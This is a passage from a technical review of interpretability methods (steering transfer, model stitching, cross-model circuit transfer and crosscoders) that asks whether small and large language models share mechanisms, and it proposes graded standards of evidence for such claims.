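Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between models. They used neutral text to fit maps between three models from different families, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 cases, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive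 by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. The models are similar in size, so this isn't a test of scale, but the results suggest that a probe's performance after transfer overstates how similarly a direction affects the two models.

*VERS* (2026) covers a much wider range of sizes. It describes a direction that makes Qwen3-1.7B reason more briefly and express doubt about its own work less often. The researchers mapped this direction into three larger Qwen3 models and measured how many fewer tokens each wrote on 400 maths problems.

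| Direction | 8B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped from the 1.7B model | 31.9% fewer | 30.2% fewer | 35.1% fewer |
| Made from the larger model's own activations | 26.7% fewer | 25.9% fewer | not run |
| Random, sent through the same map | 6.6% more | 7.2% more | 3.5% more |

The random-direction control shows that the map doesn't turn just any vector into one that shortens answers, although the random result for the 235B model comes from a different set of problems. The close match between sizes is weaker evidence, because the researchers tuned the steering strength in each model and, among settings that preserved accuracy, chose the one that came closest to the 1.7B model's reduction in answer length on practice problems.

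Using the small model to interpret the larger ones worked less well. One system attached to the 1.7B model describes activations in words, and another reconstructs them from the descriptions. Together they recovered 63% of the variance in the 1.7B model's own activations, compared with 33% in mapped activations from the 8B model and 39% in those from the 30B model. The descriptions were mostly about the text and barely reflected differences in how likely the small and large models were to start doubting when given the same passage (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19). A map can therefore carry over information about a text that both models share and miss what is specific to the larger one.

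### Stitches between models that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed between networks that have almost nothing in common. They trained one image network to name the colour of plain patches and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They then assigned each colour to a digit and trained a stitch from the colour network to the digit network, using colour patches as input. The stitched network gave the assigned digit with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried. Clusters of random numbers also worked in place of the first network's activations. In another test, they passed ordinary photographs through an image network stitched into the final layer of a birdsong classifier. This combination reached 88% accuracy on ten classes, while the birdsong classifier scored 78% on birdsong.

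Smith and colleagues attribute this to clustering. If the first network's activations form ten separate clusters, the stitch only has to move each cluster to a place that the second network assigns to the right class. When they blurred the random clusters, accuracy fell.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) helps clarify what a successful stitch shows. A fixed map can't add information that its input lacks, so the first network's activations must at least distinguish the outcomes being tested. The colour patches met this condition because each colour stood for a digit. The paper also notes that a single stitch tests only one direction, so a claim of similarity needs a good stitch each way.

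How researchers train the stitch affects the result. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes task loss matching, which trains the stitch to get the right final answer, from direct matching, which trains it to reproduce the second network's activations. Smith and colleagues used task loss matching, while Chen and colleagues used direct matching. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested whether each method would correctly identify a layer of an image network as more similar to itself than to the network's other layers. Direct matching did so every time, but task loss matching did so only 64% of the time in one type of network and 24% in another. They found that task loss matching tends to produce activations that lead to the right answer but are unlike any the second network normally has.

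Direct matching doesn't fully solve the problem. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a network to classify pictures by a single coloured pixel. Even with direct matching, this network stitched well into the deep layers of a normal network. They then fitted the map on artificial images that the first network represents almost exactly like real ones but the second may treat quite differently. With this stricter procedure, agreement fell to chance. They tested only image networks, and adapting the method to language models would be harder because text can't change in tiny steps as pixels can.

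These results don't show that the language-model stitches are spurious. Mapping ten clusters to ten places is easy, but a stitched language model has to preserve distinctions among thousands of possible next tokens, and Chen and colleagues never trained their maps on the tasks they tested. Still, a stitched model could have low loss even if the two original models compute the next token differently.

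A more flexible map is more likely to match two models that don't share a mechanism. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They matched the indirect object algorithm to language models with random weights, and the interventions had the predicted effect 100% of the time. The matching also worked for the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. Their maps connect a network to an algorithm, but the same problem applies to maps between networks.

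One reply is to restrict the map to an affine one, which is much less flexible than the maps in that proof, or to a rotation, which is more restricted still. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also tests the map on concepts it wasn't fitted on. The researchers fitted a rotation between two models' directions for some words, then used it to steer with words that shared no stem with the first set. They compared the results with those from a random direction and from a rotation fitted to wrongly paired words.

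### Predicting a larger model's circuit

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* applies a learned map to circuits instead of activations. The method, DFA for short, starts with a list $s_S$ that scores how important each attention head and MLP layer is to a task in the small model. A matrix $W$ converts this into predicted scores for the large model, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1:

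$$s_L = s_S W, \qquad m = \sigma(s_L)$$

The resulting mask $m$ controls an intervention in the large model. Each component $j$ receives a mixture of its activations on a clean and a corrupted prompt:

$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_j) A_j^{\text{corrupt}}$$

A component with a mask value of 0.8 gets 80% of its clean activation. Training adjusts $W$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{intervened}}) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{mean}(m)$$

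The first term measures how far the model's output moves from its output on the clean prompt, and the second penalises keeping too many components. Llama 1B has 528 components and Llama 3B has 700, so $W$ contains 369,600 adjustable numbers.

The researchers tested three kinds of transfer by training $W$ on the test task itself, on a closely related task (addition when testing on subtraction, for instance), or on every task except the test task. They scored each predicted circuit by the area under its faithfulness curve as they kept a growing share of the top-ranked components. From Llama 1B to 3B, the average scores were 0.38 on the same task, 0.45 on a related task and 0.44 on a held-out task.

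An untrained $W$ scored 0.25. A ranking would get exactly this score if it recovered nothing with half the components in place and then rose linearly to full performance with all of them. This may be why so many of the controls also score 0.25. The table compares held-out results with direct attribution, which computes importance scores on the 3B model itself. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the small model's scores among its components before applying the trained $W$.

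| Task | Direct attribution | DFA, held-out task | DFA, shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The paper labels direct attribution an upper bound, but DFA scores higher on four of the six tasks. The researchers suggest that attribution gives cleaner results in small models than in large ones. But direct attribution is barely above the floor on three tasks, so it was easy to beat there. The comparison is also uneven because direct attribution estimates importance from gradients, while DFA learns by intervening on the 3B model thousands of times. A fairer reference would be a mask trained on the 3B model with the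 same loss but without scores from the small model.

### How much the source circuit contributes

DFA averages 0.19 above the floor, and about 0.05 above it when the scores are shuffled among components. As a first estimate, roughly a quarter of the gain remains when the scores belong to the wrong components. About two thirds remains on the easy science questions (0.15 of 0.22), and none remains on subtraction.

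The remaining three quarters is an upper limit on what the small model's circuit for the task explains. Suppose one MLP layer in the small model scores highly on every task. Training could store a general list of the 3B model's important components in that layer's row of $W$, and the real scores would then use this list on any new task. Shuffling the scores would move the high value to another row, so performance would drop even though the small model's circuit had supplied nothing specific to the task. Giving $W$ the small model's scores for a different task would show whether the drop comes from losing task-specific information or from losing the general list. The researchers shuffled the scores only after training, so training a new $W$ on shuffled scores would also separate the two explanations.

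All but one of the held-out tasks also had a close relative in the training set. When the researchers held out addition, they still trained on subtraction, and when they held out one set of science questions, they still trained on the other. The multiple-choice task resembles both sets of science questions. The exception is the indirect object task, where DFA scored 0.31, compared with 0.28 for shuffled scores.

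Results for other pairs are weaker. These are averages over held-out tasks, using the same attribution method.

| Pair | Direct attribution | DFA | Shuffled scores | Untrained map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B to 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Llama 1B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
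| Qwen2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The researchers conclude that transfer gets harder as the gap in size grows. In Llama, however, DFA does about as well from 1B to 8B as from 1B to 3B, while direct attribution works much better on the 8B model than on the 3B model. The 1B model also predicts the 8B model's circuits better than the 3B model does, although the 3B model is closer in size. In Qwen2.5, DFA scores close to the floor for every pair, and it barely beats the shuffled control for the two pairs with a 3B target. With a different attribution method, shuffled scores reached 0.60 on multiple choice from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B, while DFA's best result was 0.36. The Llama results may also be better because Meta pruned the 1B and 3B models from the 8B model.

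The paper reports recovery as DFA's score divided by direct attribution's score, without first subtracting the floor, the score an untrained map would get. This makes weak results look better. On multiple choice from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B, the reported recovery is 28%, but an untrained map would get 23%. With the floor subtracted, recovery is (0.30 − 0.25)/(1.07 − 0.25), or 6%. For Llama 1B to 8B, the same correction lowers recovery from 50% to 34%.

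A failed transfer is weak evidence that two models work differently, because transfer can fail even when the models appear to share much of the mechanism. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium are an example. Merullo and colleagues found all the expected types of head for the indirect object task in GPT-2 Medium. Direct attribution scores 1.42 in that model, but DFA, starting from GPT-2 small, scores only 0.22 when trained on the task and 0.25 when the task is held out.

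Replacing the linear map $W$ with a small nonlinear network for Llama 1B to 3B raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.50 on the training task but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on held-out tasks. We would expect this if the extra flexibility went into fitting the training task, which is a good reason to judge a learned map only by tasks unrelated to those it was trained on.

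## Crosscoders and model diffing

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once, with one shared list of features. It learns the features and how they match across models together, whereas with stitching, researchers find features in one model and then look for a map that carries them to another. Researchers use crosscoders mainly for model diffing, comparing the internals of two models to find what they share and where they differ. Most of this work compares a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Very little compares models of different sizes, where several of the usual checks no longer apply.

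### One set of feature activations, one decoder per model

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. A crosscoder reads the activations $a^m$ of every model $m$ on the same text and computes a single activation for each feature:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{\text{enc}}\, a^m(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

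Each model has its own decoder, which converts these shared values back into that model's activations. If $d_i^m$ is the direction of feature $i$ in model $m$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat a^m(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^m + b^m$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, that keeps most features inactive:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert a^m - \hat a^m\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m\rVert$$

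A feature that helps to reconstruct only one model should end up with a very short direction in the other. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{large}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{small}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{large}}\rVert}$$

Suppose the small model's activations have two dimensions and the large model's have four. Feature 1 has the directions (3, 4) in the small model and (1, 5, 1, 3) in the large one, with lengths 5 and 6. Its $R$ is 6/11, or 0.55, so the feature counts as shared. Feature 2 has the directions (0.3, 0.4) and (2, 2, 2, 2), with lengths 0.5 and 4. Its $R$ is 0.89, so it belongs almost entirely to the large model.

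The penalty adds the two lengths so that it doesn't favor shared features over exclusive ones. If a concept's directions have lengths 3 and 4 in the two models, the penalty is 7 per unit of activation whether the crosscoder stores the concept as one shared feature or as two exclusive ones. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, it would be only 5 for the shared version and still 7 for the exclusive one, so training would favor shared features.

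Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear groups, with four to five thousand exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

### What changes when the sizes differ

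A crosscoder can be trained on models of different widths because each model has its own encoder and decoder. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one on a model with a 2,880-dimensional residual stream and another with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers still have to choose which layers to pair, how to scale the activations and how to match the tokens.

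A poor choice of layers can produce exclusive features even when the models don't differ. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of a single model, Pythia-1.4B. With a weak sparsity penalty, 28% of the features counted as exclusive to one layer. Jiralerspong and Bricken paired the middle layers of their models. Lindsey and colleagues suggest including several layers of each model when the corresponding layers are unknown.

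$R$ depends on the units of the activations. If a feature has equal lengths in both models, multiplying the large model's activations by ten raises the feature's $R$ from 0.5 to 0.91. It also multiplies the large model's squared error by 100, so training would do little to reduce the small model's error. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescaled each model's activations to the same median length and excluded activations longer than twice the batch median from the loss. Some of Qwen3-8B's activations were ten times the median length.

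These outliers can dominate the total variance. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 99.9% of it, compared with 70% in Gemma 2 9B. Rescaling the two models' activations to equal total variance would make everything outside the dominant direction about 16 times smaller in Qwen2.5 than in Gemma. A feature equally prominent in the remaining variance of both models would then have an $R$ of about 0.06 for Qwen2.5 and look exclusive to Gemma. The share varies less among Pythia models, from 93% in the 160M model to 96% in the 1.4B and 6.9B models.

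The Pythia models also share a tokenizer, so their activations can be paired token by token. For models with different tokenizers, Jiralerspong and Bricken matched stretches of text. If one tokenizer kept "1989" whole and the other split it into "198" and "9", they paired the first model's activation at "1989" with the second's at "9". This worked for over 99% of the 1,000 texts they checked.

### Shared features that look exclusive

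*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and showed two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in one, and the penalty shrinks the weaker direction to zero. For a feature whose activation is fixed at 1 and whose true length in a model is $s$, training picks the length $d$ that minimises $(s-d)^2 + \lambda d$. The solution is $d = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, true lengths of 1 in the large model and 0.3 in the small one become 0.7 and 0, so the crosscoder gives $R = 1$ instead of the correct 0.77. If small models represent many concepts weakly, this artefact would make those concepts seem to appear only at larger sizes.

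In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a concept with a feature exclusive to one model and with a combination of other features in the second model. This can happen because the penalty is the same for both arrangements.

Minder and colleagues test for both problems with a method they call Latent Scaling. For each feature that seems exclusive to the chat model, they find the multiple of its contribution that best explains the base model's reconstruction error, which reveals shrinkage. They do the same for the base model's reconstruction, which reveals decoupling. They then divide each multiple by the corresponding one for the chat model. If the feature is specific to the chat model, both ratios should be near zero. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed this test.

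Their remedy is BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the $n \times k$ strongest feature activations in a batch of $n$ inputs and setting the rest to zero. Nothing then directly pushes a direction's length towards zero. Most of the features this crosscoder assigned to the chat model passed the test.

They then tested the features causally by adding the contributions of chosen features, in the chat model's directions, to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's output distribution near the start of a response, and 59% over whole responses. With BatchTopK, they ranked the 3,176 features most specific to the chat model by relative norm. The top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the bottom half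 did slightly better than the top half, so relative norm did not predict causal importance.

Neither test can be applied directly to two sizes. Latent Scaling uses the chat model's direction inside the base model, and the causal test feeds the base model's activations to the chat model. Both rely on fine-tuning having left the two models with the same width and similar directions. One way to adapt Latent Scaling is to let the direction vary. If feature $j$ seems exclusive to the large model and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the small model's reconstruction error, the direction that best explains the error is

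$$v_j = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\,\varepsilon(x)}{\sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

If this direction explains a substantial part of the error on new text, and more than it does when the inputs are shuffled, the small model has the feature and the crosscoder failed to capture it. This test detects only shrinkage. Checking for decoupling would require fitting the direction to the small model's reconstruction instead of its error.

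BatchTopK has its own drawback in models with a dominant direction, where the features it learns can change from one training run to the next. Many combinations of features can reconstruct that direction equally well, and training with TopK, which sets the budget separately for each token, settles on a different combination each time. When Delisle and Tan retrained TopK autoencoders from another seed, they found that in several models, including three Pythia sizes, most of the features with the largest ablation effects did not recur. BatchTopK had the same problem, while an L1 penalty largely avoided it. In Delisle and Tan's crosscoders for Pythia-1.4B, only 3% to 4% of the 50 most important features recurred. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised this to 83% to 93%.

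### The pull towards shared features

There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is double that of an exclusive feature. When the dictionary is too small to hold everything, shared features fill most of it, and the remaining exclusive features each have to cover several things. In versions of a Claude model, these exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts.

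The researchers reproduced this in a simulation. With 450 true features and a dictionary with room for 4,096, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 true features and room for 1,024, the exclusive features were active more often. This matters when comparing models of different sizes because a larger model probably has more features, which would make a dictionary of fixed size more crowded.

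To reduce this pressure, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared, giving each a much lower penalty and the same direction in both models. A feature can't have the same direction in models of different widths, but the researchers also mention requiring only the lengths to be equal.

Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve part of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model, a design they call a dedicated feature crosscoder. Theirs has 131,072 features, with 5% connected only to the first model, 5% only to the second and the rest to both. They tested the design on simulated activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which existed in only one of the two simulated models. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually produced more false positives, including shared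 concepts labelled as exclusive.

They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one. It suits a study of transfer less well, because a false positive there means reporting that a model lacks something it has. The researcher also decides in advance how many features will be exclusive. This crosscoder would set aside about 6,550 features for each model even if it were trained on two copies of the same model, so the number of exclusive features doesn't measure how much the models differ.

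### The exclusivity score and persona vectors

Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score for real models, whose true features are unknown. They convert a feature's direction from one model to the other with a separately trained affine map, steer each model with its own version, and have a language model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus this rating. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the reserved features received the top score of 5 more often than a standard crosscoder's most exclusive features did.

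A high exclusivity score can also mean that the stitch failed. Chen and colleagues mapped a Greek steering vector from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, and it almost never worked, although the larger model had an effective Greek vector of its own. The score would probably classify Greek as exclusive to the smaller model.

The method found some features with a clear link to behaviour. Steering one exclusive Qwen3 feature made the model more or less aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, while steering its stitched counterpart in Llama had almost no effect. This feature appeared in all three training runs with different seeds, and a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in two. But most exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that an exclusive feature shows a difference in representation, and the other model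 may still have learned the concept.

They tested the shared features by transferring persona vectors, which are steering directions for traits such as sycophancy. They obtained a vector $v$ in Llama without using the crosscoder, picked the ten shared features whose Llama directions had the highest cosine similarity $w_i$ to it, and averaged the same features' directions in Qwen3:

$$v^{\text{Qwen}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^{\text{Qwen}}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

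Once rescaled to the original length, the sycophancy vector made Qwen3's replies sycophantic in much the same way as Llama's. No single feature was close to the original vector (the highest cosine for any trait was 0.38), so the test involved more than retrieving a feature the crosscoder had already matched. The result is good evidence that the shared features line up directions with similar effects, but it doesn't show how either model computes when to be sycophantic.

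This study compares architectures, and neither of its two model pairs can isolate the effect of scale. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B are about the same size and come from different companies. GPT-OSS-20B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differ in size, but also in training data, tokenizer and design.

### What decoder cosine can and cannot show

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a dense and a mixture-of-experts model from scratch, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters. Their best crosscoder had 18,940 shared features (82% of the total), 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model.

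That percentage depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. Some studies apply the cutoff to $R$, while others apply it to the difference between the two lengths divided by the longer one. The table converts these cutoffs to a common scale.

| Study | A feature is exclusive if its shorter direction is less than this share of the longer one |
|---|---|
| Chaudhari and colleagues | 60% |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken (simulation) | 25% |
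| Minder and colleagues | 20% |
| Delisle and Tan | 11% |
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | 5% |

Chaudhari and colleagues first trained a standard crosscoder and found that, for many of the features it classified as shared, the cosine similarity between the feature's directions in the two models was near zero. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. This doesn't follow, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary and separately trained models have no common basis, so even a perfectly shared feature should have a cosine similarity near zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken accounted for this in their simulation by applying a random transformation to the second model's concepts, including the shared ones.

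To fix the supposed problem, Chaudhari and colleagues reserved some shared features and gave them the same direction in both models, so the cosine of about 1 for these features results from the design. Some of the other features classed as shared had nearly opposite directions in the two models, which would be very unlikely by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The reserved features may have caused this. If one feature adds the vector $u$ to both models and another adds $u$ to the first and $-u$ to the second, together they add $2u$ to the first model and nothing to the second. The crosscoder would then represent one feature exclusive to the first model as two shared features.

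The cosine between feature directions is undefined when models have different widths. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, therefore used projections onto the vocabulary to compare autoencoder features from a 124-million-parameter model with features from models of 7 and 8 billion. This method suits the Pythia suite, where all sizes have the same tokenizer, but it captures only a feature's direct effect on the output, not its effect on later layers. For two models of the same width, the study compared directions directly because both have the GPT-2 architecture, but a shared architecture doesn't give separately trained models a common basis.

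### Crosscoders over training checkpoints

Checkpoints from one training run have the same width, tokenizer and data. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from Pythia-1B and from OLMo and BLOOM models of similar size. They wanted to know which features matter for subject-verb agreement at each stage of training. Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion.

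Relative decoder norm shows where a feature is present but not whether the model uses it for the task. They therefore estimated each feature's indirect effect (IE), the amount by which setting it to zero lowers the log-probability of the right verb form relative to the wrong one. For checkpoints 1 and 2, the relative indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(1)}| + |\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}$$

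With three checkpoints, each gets a share of the total. At checkpoints taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, while one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that more abstract features gradually replace those for specific tokens.

The same measure would work for two model sizes, with some changes. It ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that adds 0.3 in the small model scores 0.25 whether it adds or subtracts 0.1 in the large one. This would matter for copy suppression, which helps in Pythia but hurts in GPT-2 small. A ratio can also be the same for two large effects as for two negligible ones. A study across sizes should report both signed effects, each divided by that model's total performance on the task.

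### Null crosscoders

A null crosscoder is trained on a pair of models that don't differ in the respect under study, to show how many exclusive features the method produces anyway. Delisle and Tan gave a crosscoder two identical copies of Pythia-1.4B's activations and found no exclusive features at any penalty they tried. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical activations contain no differences for the crosscoder to separate.

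Their other pairs show how much the count depends on the settings. The table gives the results with the L1 penalty from Lindsey and colleagues.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Layers 12 and 16: active features | Layers 12 and 16: exclusive | Step 71,000 and final: active features | Step 71,000 and final: exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,708 | 28.0% | 2,433 | 14.1% |
| 0.003 | 620 | 7.2% | 756 | 0.2% |
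| 0.01 | 63 | 1.1% | 73 | 0.1% |

The two layers and the two checkpoints are the same in every row, but the share of exclusive features falls by a factor of 26 for the layers and more than 100 for the checkpoints. With TopK or the joined-vector penalty, the same pairs gave no exclusive features. A percentage of exclusive features therefore means little without a null crosscoder trained at the same settings.

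The natural null for a question about scale is a pair of models of the same size that differ only in seed. A researcher comparing Pythia-70M with Pythia-410M could train one crosscoder on the two sizes, one on two seeds of the 70M model and one on two seeds of the 410M model. Exclusive features would be evidence of an effect of size only to the extent that they outnumber those in the two nulls. The researcher would also need to retrain each crosscoder from another seed, because only 60% to 73% of all features in Delisle and Tan's standard crosscoders recurred after such retraining.

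A claim that two models share features also needs a null for comparison. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) used crosscoders to compare parliamentary speech across languages and periods, and grouped sentences that had the same length but were not translations of each other. The crosscoder still described each group with a single list of features. The paper used random directions and probes with permuted labels to check what the features meant. Checking whether a match between two models is real needs a different control, a crosscoder trained on activations from mismatched texts. Any features this crosscoder classes as shared must come from chance or from general properties such as a token's position.

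### Crosscoders trained on several model sizes

Only one published crosscoder appears to have been trained to study the effect of model size, in a preliminary experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. Jiralerspong and Bricken overlook it when they write that crosscoders had only ever compared base models with fine-tuned ones. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, so every feature had 30 direction lengths, one for each sampled layer of each model. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate each feature's list of lengths as a weighted sum of the same four patterns.

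The early layers of all three models shared one pattern, and their later layers shared another. The middle layers had one pattern in the smallest model and a different one in the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that new kinds of representation emerge in the middle layers as models grow.

This is an interesting lead, and the pattern shared by the two larger models counts against the split being only chance variation between training runs. But the crosscoder used the L1 penalty, which could have shrunk features to zero in the smallest model if it represents them weakly. The researchers also chose the number of patterns, and a different number might have divided the layers differently. They hadn't yet examined the features responsible or intervened on them, so the result concerns only representations.

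In another approach to model diffing, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model and continue training it as the model changes through fine-tuning, to see which features change. This method doesn't extend directly to models of different sizes because it requires both models to have the same width. The closest equivalent for two sizes is to transfer the autoencoder with a stitch first, as Chen and colleagues did.

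Compute doesn't explain why so few crosscoders have been trained on models of different sizes. For their 8-billion-parameter models, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three GPUs to collect the activations and a day on one GPU to train each crosscoder. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B would be a good first pair for a crosscoder across sizes because they have the same number of layers and attention heads.

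### From a shared feature to a shared mechanism

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether crosscoder features reflect real differences in how models process information or only differences in representation. The same question applies to similarities. A shared feature means that activations in the two models vary together, but each model might compute the feature differently and use it for different things.

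One reason for caution is that the encoder adds up the evidence from both models, so it could detect a feature entirely from the large model's activations. If the large model represents sarcasm and the small one only exclamation marks, the two will often occur together, and the crosscoder might store them as one shared feature. Running the encoder on each model's activations separately would reveal this, provided the researcher rescales the input to make up for the missing half.

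*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studied how features combine in the MLP layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. On average, the strongest feature made up only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Keeping only that feature for each neuron and token retained 10% of the MLP's contribution to performance. Most of the computation therefore depends on combinations of features, which a list of shared features doesn't describe. Separate crosscoders for Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters showed similar trade-offs between reconstruction error and concentrating each neuron's input on one feature. This suggests that features interact to a similar degree in these models, but doesn't show that the same features interact.

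Closing the gap requires interventions on the same feature in both models. To change feature $i$ from its current value $f_i$ to a new value $f'_i$, the researcher edits each model's activations along its own direction:

$$a^m \leftarrow a^m + (f'_i - f_i)\, d_i^m$$

This leaves the other features and the reconstruction error unchanged. With this edit and ordinary ablations, a researcher can test how the feature is used and where it comes from.

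1. Set the feature to zero in both models and compare the damage to the task, as a share of each model's performance. Features that are active equally often but have nothing to do with the task provide a baseline.
2. Give the feature the value it has on a corrupted prompt and check that both models change their answers as the proposed algorithm predicts.
3. Ablate the heads or MLP layers that are supposed to produce the feature, and measure how far its activation falls, reading it from each model separately.
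4. Change the feature and measure the effect on a second shared feature in a later layer.

The first two tests concern the feature's causal role, and the last two concern the connections that make up a mechanism. Suppose a crosscoder for Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B had a shared feature for a repeated name, and the feature passed the first two tests in both models. The circuits that Tigges and colleagues found suggest that the third test would trace the feature to induction heads alone in the smaller model, and to induction and duplicate-token heads in the larger one.

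## A study design and standards for claiming the same mechanism

Circuit analysis, model stitching and crosscoders can all reveal similarities between a small model and a large one, but the claims these similarities can support range from "both have heads with this attention pattern" to "both run the same algorithm". Researchers need to decide which claim to test before choosing experiments. The table lists five grades of claim about models of two sizes, with copying a repeated sequence as the example.

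| Claim | Evidence required | Wording it permits | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Both models do the task well above chance on the same prompts | "Both models can copy a repeated sequence." | One model performs near chance |
| Same signature | Some heads in both models pass a score threshold fixed in advance, and heads in untrained models don't | "Both models have heads with an induction attention pattern." | No head in one of the models passes |
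| Same causal role | Ablating the matching heads costs both models a similar share of performance, beyond the effect of random ablations and within a margin fixed in advance | "Ablating induction heads impairs copying about equally in both models." | The difference is clearly larger than the margin |
| Same algorithm | Swapping the value that each step should carry changes both models' answers as predicted, and the steps connect as predicted | "One description of the steps predicts the effects of interventions in both models." | Swaps give the wrong answers, or a step works without the input it should need |
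| Successful prediction at a new size | The researcher records predictions before examining the larger model, and the results match | "The account developed at 160M to 1B predicted the results at 2.8B." | A result falls outside the predicted range |

The grades are not strictly nested. A large model with many backup heads could run the same algorithm as a small one and still lose less performance when its main heads are ablated. The last row is a harder test of the other claims because researchers must record their prediction before seeing the large model's results, so they can't adjust their account to fit. None of the wordings includes "the mechanism", because several circuits can often explain the same results.

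### The wording of claims

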